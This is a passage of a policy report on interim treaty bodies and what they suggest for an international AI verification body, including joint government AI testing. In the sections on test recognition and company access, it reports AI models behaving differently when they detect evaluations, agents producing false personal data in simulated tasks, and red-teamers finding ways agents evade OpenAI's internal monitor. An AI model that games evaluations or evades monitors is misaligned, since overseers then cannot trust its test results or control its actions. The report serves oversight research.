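In June 1946 the assembly urged every member to ratify the convention and asked them to deposit their ratifications together on 1 March 1947. Britain, New Zealand and several European countries still had obligations under an older aviation treaty and did not want the permanent organization to start, and elect its council, before they could join. The United States objected to waiting for them. Britain deposited its ratification on the agreed day, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953). ICAO records that Spain deposited the 26th ratification four days later, and the convention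 entered into force on 4 April.

The assembly had also decided that the interim council and staff would continue under their existing rules until the permanent organization replaced them. The permanent organization's first assembly opened on 6 May, and on 28 May the new council elected Edward Warner, who had led the interim council, as its president. According to ICAO, the secretariat grew from 85 people in January 1946 to 190 by the end of that year and 250 in July 1947.

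### A secretariat without its organization

The trade commission began in a similar way. In March 1948 a United Nations conference in Havana finished the charter of an International Trade Organization, and 52 delegations approved a resolution creating an interim commission to prepare the organization's first conference. The full commission met once, on 20 March, and delegated all its powers to an executive committee of 18 governments. The WTO's *Institutions and Procedure*, a history of these bodies, reports that the commission had done most of its preparatory work by 1949, including a draft budget and staff rules.

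By the end of 1950 only Liberia had accepted the International Trade Organization's charter without conditions, and Australia had accepted on condition that Britain and the United States did too. On 6 December 1950 the US State Department announced that it would not submit the charter to Congress again. Ten years later *The International Trade Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a chapter in the United Nations' 1960 yearbook, still described the organization as "Not yet established".

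The commission was supposed to end when the new organization appointed a director-general. That never happened, so nothing ended the commission, but it had almost no work left.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) gave the interim commission's staff a new job. Governments had negotiated the GATT in 1947 to put part of the charter into effect early, and had been applying it provisionally since 1 January 1948. *The Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson, 1994) explains that they avoided a formal ratification by promising to follow it only as far as their existing laws allowed. The GATT was an agreement, not an organization, and had no staff, so in September 1948 its members asked the interim commission to provide secretariat services and agreed to reimburse it.

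From 1951 the commission's staff worked only for the GATT, whose members paid the whole cost. Before that, the commission had also relied on advances from the United Nations, which it repaid in 1953. Each GATT member contributed according to its share of trade, with a minimum of 0.03 per cent of the budget in later years. Here too, members paid late. In October 1987 the director-general asked for permission to overdraw the GATT's bank account if contributions did not arrive, but the members did not adopt the proposal.

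After 1950 the commission's executive committee met only four times. At three of these meetings it appointed the new head of the GATT to serve also as the commission's executive secretary. The GATT got its legal capacity from the commission, even though the organization the commission was meant to prepare for did not exist. Without the second title, the secretariat could not have signed contracts or taken part in the UN pension fund.

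### Why governments kept the arrangement

In 1955 GATT members agreed on a small permanent body, the Organization for Trade Cooperation. Too few governments accepted the agreement for it to enter into force. The United States opposed it, and according to Patterson and Patterson the other governments apparently did not feel strongly about it.

Governments had little reason to replace the GATT's existing secretariat with a new organization. In the 1950s and 1960s the GATT had fairly few members, with similar views, and its main work was cutting tariffs and import quotas. It could settle most disputes informally. Its first head, Eric Wyndham White, thought that strict attention to legal rules did little for trade negotiations. Keeping the secretariat also meant that no government had to ask its parliament to approve a new organization.

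The drawbacks became clearer over time. Because the GATT's provisional terms let members keep applying older national laws, the United States could put extra duties on subsidized imports without first showing that they had injured an American industry. From 1961 the secretariat also did the administrative work for a series of textile agreements that contradicted the GATT's rules. In the 1970s members put new rules into separate agreements because the GATT was so hard to amend. Only some members signed each agreement, and each had its own procedure for disputes.

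By the 1990s the United States wanted rules on services, investment and intellectual property. Eichengreen and Odell (1996) argue in *The United States, the ITO, and the WTO* that the GATT could not deliver these because its members could opt out of any agreement they disliked. The World Trade Organization (WTO) required members to accept its agreements as a single package.

Ministers signed the WTO agreement in April 1994, and it entered into force on 1 January 1995. A preparatory committee got the new organization ready in only eleven meetings between April and December. The committee worked this fast partly because it had an experienced secretariat from the first day.

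Under the transfer agreement, the old commission's staff would do the WTO's work until the WTO appointed its own staff, by 30 June 1995 at the latest. On that day the commission would dissolve. After 47 years of open-ended provisional arrangements, members evidently wanted firm dates. They also agreed to end the original GATT one year after the WTO agreement entered into force, or two years at most if they extended it.

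Goldstein and Sykes argue that the original GATT was, on balance, more flexible than the WTO, the permanent organization that followed it, and that rigid rules weakened American support for the WTO. The GATT may therefore have lasted so long partly because it bound its members less tightly.

### What separates the three outcomes

Like the aviation organization, the test-ban commission provides a service that its members use every day. Its treaty has stalled and its founding text sets no end date, as with the trade commission. But no other treaty in force depends on its staff, as the GATT did on the trade commission's. Its agreements on tsunami warnings are useful, but they are a by-product of the monitoring network and would hardly keep the commission going by themselves.

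| | Civil aviation | Trade | Test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| States needed for entry into force | Any 26 | In practice, the United States | 44 named states |
| Daily service | Technical standards and regional planning | Staff for the GATT | Monitoring data and analysis |
| Time limit | Three years | None | None |
| Other agreement in need of a secretariat | A minor one, on transit flights | The GATT | None |
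| Result | Handover after 22 months | 47 years as the GATT's secretariat, then transfer to the WTO | Still provisional after 30 years |

The entry-into-force rule seems to matter most. The chemical weapons treaty also needed a set number of ratifications from any states, and its commission handed over to the OPCW after four years. Open Skies needed ratification by particular states and took almost ten years. Five cases are too few to prove this, and their subjects differ a great deal, but waiting for a particular government understandably takes longer than waiting for whichever governments are ready.

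Providing a useful daily service helps an interim body survive but does not bring the treaty into force. The trade commission had done most of its own work by 1949 and might well have closed without the GATT. The test-ban commission lasts because its signatories pay for the data every year, and it would have no other members to fund it if they stopped.

A time limit on the interim body did no harm in aviation, where ratification by any 26 states was enough to bring the treaty into force. The test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 particular states, so under a time limit any one of them could have shut down the monitoring network by not ratifying. A three-year limit would have closed the commission in November 1999, the year the US Senate voted against ratification. The Open Skies signatories had a milder version, since they had to renew their provisional arrangements periodically. Renewal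 makes governments decide openly whether to continue, but where it needs consensus, a single opponent can end the arrangement.

### Does a working interim body remove the pressure to ratify?

The trade case is the best historical evidence for Iran's argument that a working interim system makes states less inclined to ratify. In 1948–50 the GATT was the American "exit option", Eichengreen and Odell's term for a country's best alternative to an agreement. The United States mainly wanted lower tariffs, and the first round of GATT negotiations had already produced some cuts. Congress could ignore the trade charter and still expect further cuts. The failure of the 1955 organization fits the argument too, because by then the improvised secretariat was working well.

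But the GATT made the charter dispensable, not the interim commission, because the GATT gave governments the tariff cuts they wanted. The United States would have had the same alternative even if the GATT's members had hired their staff somewhere else.

The exit option was only one of several causes. Eichengreen and Odell think the American negotiators consulted Congress too little and came home with a charter that Congress did not want. President Truman then used his political capital on the Cold War and Korea. They suggest that a determined effort by Truman might still have got the charter through. If so, the GATT made rejection easier but not inevitable.

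Aviation is a counterexample. The provisional organization gave its members technical standards, regional planning and a place to negotiate, and they still ratified the convention within two years. Ratification gave them more, including binding standards and a chance to sit on the permanent council, and the provisional organization could not continue indefinitely.

The argument therefore seems right if the states whose ratification is still needed can already get most of what they want from the treaty and can expect the interim arrangement to continue. The test ban only partly meets the first condition, because no signatory can request an inspection yet, but it clearly meets the second.

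Defenders of interim bodies can also argue that closing them would do little to bring their treaties into force. Closing the trade commission in 1950 would probably not have changed any votes in Congress, and the GATT would have had to find another secretariat. Closing the test-ban commission would end the supply of data with little prospect of gaining a ratification. The governments that have ratified and pay their dues would lose the most, while North Korea, India and Pakistan, which have not signed, would lose little.

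## Do interim verification tools last when the technology they watch changes?

A verification tool can go out of date because its equipment wears out, someone builds a better instrument, or the technology it monitors changes. Money and spare parts can deal with wear. Changes in the technology are harder to deal with, because even an instrument in perfect condition may then be measuring the wrong thing.

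### Stations that wear out

The CTBTO began certifying monitoring stations around 2000, and much of their equipment is near the end of its life. According to Bazarragchaa and Bianchi (2025), both on the commission's staff, seismic equipment is passing 20 years in the field, and some manufacturers no longer support it. In a survey of station operators (CTBTO, 2025), most systems had been running for more than 16 years. About 60 per cent of the stations might need infrastructure work, mainly on the power supply or housing.

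The commission has not kept up with replacing station equipment. In *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, Pérez Campos (2025), who directs the monitoring division, reports that the commission had revalidated only 60 of 273 certified stations. Revalidation is a new check after a major change of equipment, and Pérez Campos uses it as a rough measure of replacement. The pace has picked up since. According to the CTBTO, the commission worked on 62 replacement projects in 2025 and finished 13. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped meeting requirements or were about to.

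The commission's staff use a scoring method to rank equipment for replacement. The CTBTO describes the method as giving "recommendations, not decisions". The score depends on the equipment's age relative to its expected life, whether anyone still makes or supports it, and how many sensor sites the station has, since losing one site matters less at a station with many.

The total cost is unclear. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy*, assessed the network's needs for the twenty years from 2026 and found a "critical funding gap", but gave no figure. Rebuilding the underwater sound station at Robinson Crusoe Island in Chile took four years and more than $20 million, according to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. That gives an idea of the upper end, since the station was destroyed by a tsunami rather than ordinary wear, and most stations are on land.

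Perez Campos and Grobbelaar advise against running equipment until it fails, because a failed station may send no data for a long time. They also expect a neglected network to locate fewer events to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area an inspection may search. Twenty-two stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and the area of uncertainty was 880 square kilometres. In 2017, 134 stations detected its sixth test and the area was 109 square kilometres, though that explosion was also far larger.

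If the money does not come, the fallback is to rely more on governments' own monitoring and voluntary help. That would keep some data coming but return part of the work to governments whose claims the network is supposed to check.

### Better instruments

An old instrument may still work when a better one appears, so a commission can choose when to replace it. The CTBTO is now installing a new generation of more sensitive and more reliable detectors for radioactive gases. By mid-2025, one type was certified and operating at four stations, in Brazil, Japan, Norway and Sweden, and the CTBTO was planning to install three other types. It added five new systems in 2025.

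Besides new detectors, the upgrade requires the data centre to adapt its software and the commission to revalidate each station. A more sensitive detector will also pick up more xenon from reactors and medical isotope plants, so analysts need to know what the normal background looks like. Iran wants the measurement of that background stopped for now.

Open Skies had a similar problem with its cameras. The negotiators designed the certification procedures around film, and members later began to replace film with digital cameras. The 30-centimetre limit still worked because it describes the picture, whatever the medium, but the method for measuring it had to change because inspectors could no longer examine negatives. The treaty lets the Open Skies Consultative Commission deal with improved sensors, so members did not need to amend the text.

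But that commission decides by consensus, and even a camera can become a political issue. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify a Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then signed the certificate days later.

### Chemicals missing from the lists

The chemical weapons ban has had to adapt to changes in the weapons it covers. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were not on the convention's schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. They were already illegal as weapons because the ban also covers unlisted chemicals. In November 2019, the OPCW's members agreed to add them to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. These were the first additions since the convention was signed.

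The inspectors' approved portable instrument depends on a database of reference spectra, so it could also miss a new agent, even when working as designed, until someone adds the agent's spectrum.

Production methods have changed as well. The convention requires states to declare large plants that produce certain organic chemicals "by synthesis", a phrase that suggests a conventional chemical plant. Companies can now make some chemicals with enzymes or engineered microbes, and others in small continuous-flow reactors instead of the large vessels used in the 1990s. The OPCW's scientific advisers have recommended that biological production also count as synthesis. Until member states agree on this, they could reasonably differ on whether to declare plants that use biological methods.

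### What a technical body can update

How easily a treaty body can respond depends on where the negotiators put the outdated rule.

| Item | Where it is fixed | How it changes | Possible before entry into force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT ban on all nuclear explosions | Treaty article | Amendment, which any party can block | No |
| CTBT station locations | Annex to the protocol | Simplified procedure for technical changes | No, except to correct errors |
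| CTBT requirements for detectors | Draft operational manuals | Decision of the commission | Yes, as a draft |
| CWC schedules of chemicals | Annex to the convention | Simplified procedure for technical changes | No |
| Open Skies 30-centimetre limit | Treaty article | Amendment | No |
| Open Skies method for measuring resolution | Decision of the consultative commission | New decision by consensus | Yes, under provisional application |

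Under the simplified procedures, the executive council recommends a change, which passes if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the change goes to the conference of the parties. These procedures are much easier than an amendment, but an interim body cannot use them. Nothing in a treaty's annexes can therefore be changed between signature and entry into force, even if everyone agrees that it is out of date.

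This has been tolerable for the test ban. A slightly misplaced station is a nuisance, but the physics of a nuclear explosion has not changed since 1996, so a well-maintained seismometer from 2000 can still record one. One exception is quantum computing, which Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list among the threats to data security, presumably because it could let someone forge the digital signatures that stations add to their data.

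### A target that moves every year

AI resembles the chemical case but changes much faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes algorithmic progress and distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed limit on training computation allows more capable systems every year.

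Distributed training spreads the work over several sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Inspectors who visited only the biggest sites would miss it. An agreement on training might also need to cover what happens afterwards, because developers can improve a finished model with further training or let it do more computation when it answers.

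Scher and Thiergart use a limit on training computation in their examples, but only as a stand-in for risk. The EU's AI Act also uses a computation threshold, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that figure without a new law. This is better than a fixed threshold, provided the Commission changes the figure in time.

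### From a million dollars to 35

The cost of using AI shows how quickly a fixed number can lose its meaning. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they found that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose that a capability costs $1 million to use when states sign an agreement, and that the interim lasts four years, roughly as long as the OPCW's:

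$1,000,000 ÷ 13⁴ = $1,000,000 ÷ 28,561 ≈ $35

At signature, only a government or a company might pay for this capability. Four years later, almost anyone could.

The calculation assumes a steady rate, but Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows. The cost of achieving a score falls 75-fold a year when the score has just been reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other studies also get very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 24.5-fold a year for the mathematics benchmark MATH 500 and 3.23-fold for a harder one, AIME 2024.

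Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the market for AI services as a whole. Adjusted for the quality of the models, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 to 2026, which means that they roughly halved. Counted per completed task, they stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more text to work through a problem. Applying each rate for four years gives these results:

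| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall | A $1 million capability after four years |
|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 score | 24.5-fold | $3 |
| Average of five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | $35 |
| Scores already two years old (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | $2,050 |
| AIME 2024 score | 3.23-fold | $9,200 |
| Quality-adjusted market prices (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | $54,000 |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | None | $1 million |

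The benchmark figures seem more relevant than Zhu's to a body worried about misuse, since someone who wants a dangerous capability will look for the cheapest model that has it. Zhu's figures are a useful warning for long, open-ended work, where the total cost can be high even if each answer is cheap.

The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and the cost of help with a biological weapon may not fall at the same rate. The prices are what customers pay to run an existing model, so they do not show how fast training costs are falling. Some companies may also be selling below cost. Four years is a long time to extend any trend, and the $35 figure is best read as an illustration. But a threshold set in dollars would become outdated even if prices fell 4.7-fold a year.

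### Tests that stop working

A benchmark goes out of date once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, because it can no longer distinguish between them. GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, appeared in November 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 got about 39 per cent right. Two years later the best models scored above 90 per cent. A body that had adopted the test at the start of a four-year interim period would have needed a new one halfway through.

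Cheap models soon match the scores that the best models reached first. Roodman and Bye estimate that scoring 75 per cent on the same test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

Questions can also leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Zhu removed benchmarks that showed signs of this and found that the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. However, the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift compared with the total of 0.73. A contaminated test might therefore still show a verification body which model is strongest, but be useless for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, because the measured distances between models are unreliable.

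A more awkward problem is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked them which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now more than a year old, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92.

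In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, although a transcript showing that recognition does not prove it. If a model does behave differently, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Nuclear test monitoring does not have this problem, because an explosion produces the same waves whether or not a seismometer is nearby.

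### What is worth building early

An interim AI body should not put much work into a fixed set of test questions, or into a numerical threshold that only a treaty amendment can change. It would still need questions for its testers and a threshold so that governments know the limit, but it should expect to replace both every year or so. The CTBTO plans to update its strategy for maintaining stations every six years, which is sensible for seismometers but far too slow for AI tests. Even the 27 months between the Salisbury attack and the new chemical schedules would be too long. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they would fall more than 300-fold in that time.

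The procedure for making new tests should last longer than the tests themselves. The chemical weapons laboratories had to identify chemicals in new samples at each proficiency test, under rules that stayed much the same. An AI body could likewise agree on who writes the questions, who may see them and how to score the answers, then change the questions as often as necessary. Governments may object that a body free to change its tests could use them against a country it dislikes. That objection is fair, so governments would need to agree on the procedure before anyone knows which country's models will do badly. But if every change needs consensus, the country with the most to hide can block new tests.

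Access agreements also remain useful when the technology changes. The CTBTO's agreements with host states cover maintenance and upgrades, so the commission can put a new detector in the same building without negotiating from scratch. Similarly, an agreement that gives AI testers access to a company's new models will outlast one that lists specific models. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres now, whereas most of the more sophisticated methods need years of research.

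Secure facilities should also keep much of their value, because testers will need somewhere to examine a secret model regardless of what it can do. But the computers inside will age, and the locks and software will need upgrades as attackers improve.

Trained staff are probably the most adaptable asset, but only if the body retains them and keeps training them. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list the loss of expert knowledge among the risks to the monitoring network, along with the shortage of spare parts. An AI tester who spent four years waiting for a treaty without testing new models would also have outdated skills.

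## Do today's joint government AI tests already amount to a preparatory body?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, is the nearest thing to a preparatory commission for AI. Through it, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have tested AI models together three times. They learned much about how hard it is for two governments to get the same result. But the network has no treaty to prepare for, China is not a member, and no company is obliged to give it access to an unreleased model.

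### From safety to measurement

The United States launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In their mission statement, the members said the network "is intended to be a forum", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency. The United States became the first chair, and the members left the rest of the governance for later discussion. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but as separate grants rather than a budget for the network.

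The network had no settled chair from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 until July, according to slides from Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from the network's name and made the United Kingdom coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

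The network's members have different aims for it. Britain's AI minister spoke of making public trust the foundation of progress. The US government said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its participation aims to spread practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim is legitimate for a group of friendly governments, but it would be odd for a body that hoped to test Chinese models with China's consent.

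### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, all anonymous |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking tasks | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Singapore, Australia, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, France, South Korea, United Kingdom, European Union, Australia |

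The first exercise was the simplest and probably the most useful for verification. Three institutes gave the same public tests to the same model, which Meta lets anyone download. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore and the United States put the same eight worked examples in their prompts, but Singapore scored the model at 89.9 per cent and the United States at 96.4. The teams then shared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final number from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

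The institutes chose to run the reading test differently, so debugging could not remove those differences. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave only basic ones. The model scored 82.7 in the US test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's.

If a treaty had set a limit of 80 on that test, the model would have been over the limit in Washington and under it in London and Singapore, even though none of the three had made a mistake. A government that wanted to keep its own company's model under a limit could simply test it less thoroughly. The chemical weapons laboratories had less of this problem because the organisers of their proficiency tests knew what was in the samples. AI testers have no known correct score to check their results against.

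In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked whether two models still handled harmful requests safely in other languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan each repeated one language on their own systems. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, with results for all languages within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who checked its grades found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

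The United Kingdom ran the hacking tasks, on one of the two models. Having learned from the first exercise, the institutes agreed on their prompts before they started, which sped up the review. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that any model is "safe or appropriate for release". A verification body would exist largely to make such judgements possible.

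The third exercise tested agents, AI models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, such as making a fake identity or handling a file with a malicious instruction hidden in it. The two models tested acted safely in 46 per cent and 23 per cent of tasks on average.

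These figures are less alarming than they look, partly because the score mixes safety with competence. For some harmless tasks, the institutes also counted it as a failure if the agent refused or could not work the tools. They ran each model only once per language. Each institute judged the answers in its own languages, and some annotators insisted on a pass or fail where others readily chose "not applicable", so differences between languages may partly reflect differences between annotators.

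The AI judges disagreed with the people in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, usually because they were more lenient. In one task, the AI judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some agents noticed that the test was a simulation. One of them still produced false personal data, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly.

The French and South Korean institutes tried variations. The French institute suspected that the instructions for the AI judges were needlessly complicated, because they asked the judge to identify the type of task when the testers already knew it, so it wrote a simpler version. The South Korean institute found that changing the randomness of a model's answers made no significant difference to safety, and that larger models generally did better than smaller ones, with one exception on fraud that it could not explain.

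For the hacking tasks, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia first ran two models with identical settings, then each changed different settings. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that doubling the amount of text a model could produce led to almost no extra successes. The models had also run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but a stronger model might have got past the faults, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

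The network has published less about the models with each exercise. In the first, it named the model and gave its scores. In the second, it named both models but did not say which scores belonged to which, and in the third it named none. Withholding these details presumably makes it easier for companies and governments to cooperate, and is reasonable while the aim is to improve methods. But governments can't use a verification body's results unless they know which model the results apply to.

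### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

The network does not appear to have announced a fourth exercise. Since the San Diego meeting it has concentrated on written guidance. In February 2026 members published a list of points they agreed on, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting methods fully enough for others to repeat it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists what they had not settled, including how much to publish about tests of dangerous capabilities and how flexible a standard report form should be.

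The first full guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It explains how to choose existing tests, run them and find errors. In response to the main lesson of the first exercise, it recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way but allows them to vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's abilities. Evaluators should record every prompt change and its effect on the results.

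This is sensible scientific advice, but all three institutes could have followed it and still reported three different scores on the reading test. A treaty would need a firmer rule, perhaps one that counts only the highest score any accredited tester obtains.

The guidance is also narrow. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. An agreement on dangerous AI would rely most on those tests. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although common approaches to interpreting tests were among the network's four founding priorities. After a meeting in Seoul that month, members planned to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

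### The network beside a preparatory commission

| | Chemical weapons and test-ban commissions | AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty to prepare for | Signed text with a list of tasks | None |
| Legal personality | Yes, under a founding resolution | None announced |
| Secretariat | Its own staff, led by an executive secretary | Members' institutes, with the United Kingdom as coordinator |
| Budget | Yearly contributions from every signatory | No common budget announced |
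| Procedures | Draft manuals for the first conference to approve | Voluntary guidance on one type of test |
| Access | Agreements with host states | Models that anyone can use, or whatever a company offers |
| Members that matter most | The United States, Russia and China all signed | The United States, but not China |

By this comparison, the network is not a preparatory commission, but some of the gaps would be easy to close. Legal personality and a secretariat need only a resolution and some money, and the chemical weapons commission had both within a month of its founding. The AI institutes already employ people who can do the work, while the chemical weapons commission had no such staff until its last few months.

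The lack of a treaty text is a much more serious problem. The test-ban commission knew from its first day where to build its stations and what kind of event they had to detect. The AI institutes don't know whether a future agreement would limit training, forbid certain capabilities, require safeguards or only oblige governments to report incidents. Each would need different tests, so the network has stuck to methods that would be useful for any of them. That is probably the right choice, but it means nobody can say how close the network is to being ready.

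China's absence matters nearly as much, because the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. The institutes could test those models without China's permission, just as a seismic station in Kazakhstan can record a tremor in China, but they would need a Chinese company's permission to test a model it keeps private. The test-ban commission also had to wait for Chinese data, but China was a member from the start.

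A better comparison for the network is GSETT-3, the trial seismic network whose work the test-ban commission took over. By that standard, the AI network has made a respectable start. But GSETT-3 already had working stations and a data centre, while the AI institutes have exchanged results three times.

### What companies have let outsiders see

The joint exercises did not depend on secret information. Anyone could download the named models. The third exercise also included a closed model, but its write-up describes no special access. Two members of the network, the American and British institutes, have gone further in work outside it. According to NIST, they tested OpenAI's o1 model for a limited period before its release in December 2024 and gave their findings to the company first.

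The deepest recent access has gone to METR, a private, independent American organization that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it published two reviews of leading companies, each with the company's agreement.

The first, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, came out on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

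METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check that judgment without seeing the examples.

Two days later METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI wrote that month in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

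These reviews are good evidence that access by consent can produce unwelcome findings, since both companies agreed to let METR in and neither review was especially flattering. The reviews also differ in how much their findings depend on trust, which matters for verification. If someone finds a way around a monitor, the company can repeat it and fix the fault, so the finding doesn't depend much on trust, but a conclusion that risk is low could be wrong because of something the reviewers didn't see.

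In Vienna every signatory gets the original recordings, so NORSAR could check the American claim about Lop Nur independently. No government outside the United States can check METR's reviews that way. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that this kind of access produces useful results. Part of the answer must be to have more than one reviewer see the same material and to prevent companies from choosing a friendlier reviewer next time.

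### The political statements of 2026

Governments talked about AI verification much more in the autumn of 2026 than before, but so far they have promised little.

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a one-page appeal. Twenty-two leaders had joined by then, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). By the next day the list covered 21 countries and the European Commission. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls for companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. The leaders also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and "enable verification".

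The appeal commits its signatories to nothing. It asks the UN only to explore the idea, and "mandatory" testing would need laws that the text doesn't promise. The signatories also have little control over the leading companies. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the governments that had not signed. Only five of the network's ten members had signed at the launch.

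The Paris Declaration of 9 November has fewer governments but includes companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China and Google did not sign. The Élysée, as host, published the same text under the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

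The declaration's firmest promise is that developers will build shutdown mechanisms into their models that work during training and internal use as well. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. These steps could be useful to NAAIMES, which the declaration names as a way to make results more comparable.

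The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise without changing anything it does. The text has no deadlines or penalties, and the governments agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information on incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. That criticism seems fair, though no companies backed the appeal in September.

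The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, including independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact has no text yet, and so far only Britain has committed to anything, which is to seek an agreement. One advantage over the other two statements is that the United States and China both belong to the G20.

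The talks between the United States and China matter most and have produced the least in writing. In September the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. A preparatory commission needs a signed text before it can start, and the two governments have not yet published any joint text on testing.

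## What could an interim AI testing body do, and would it be believed?

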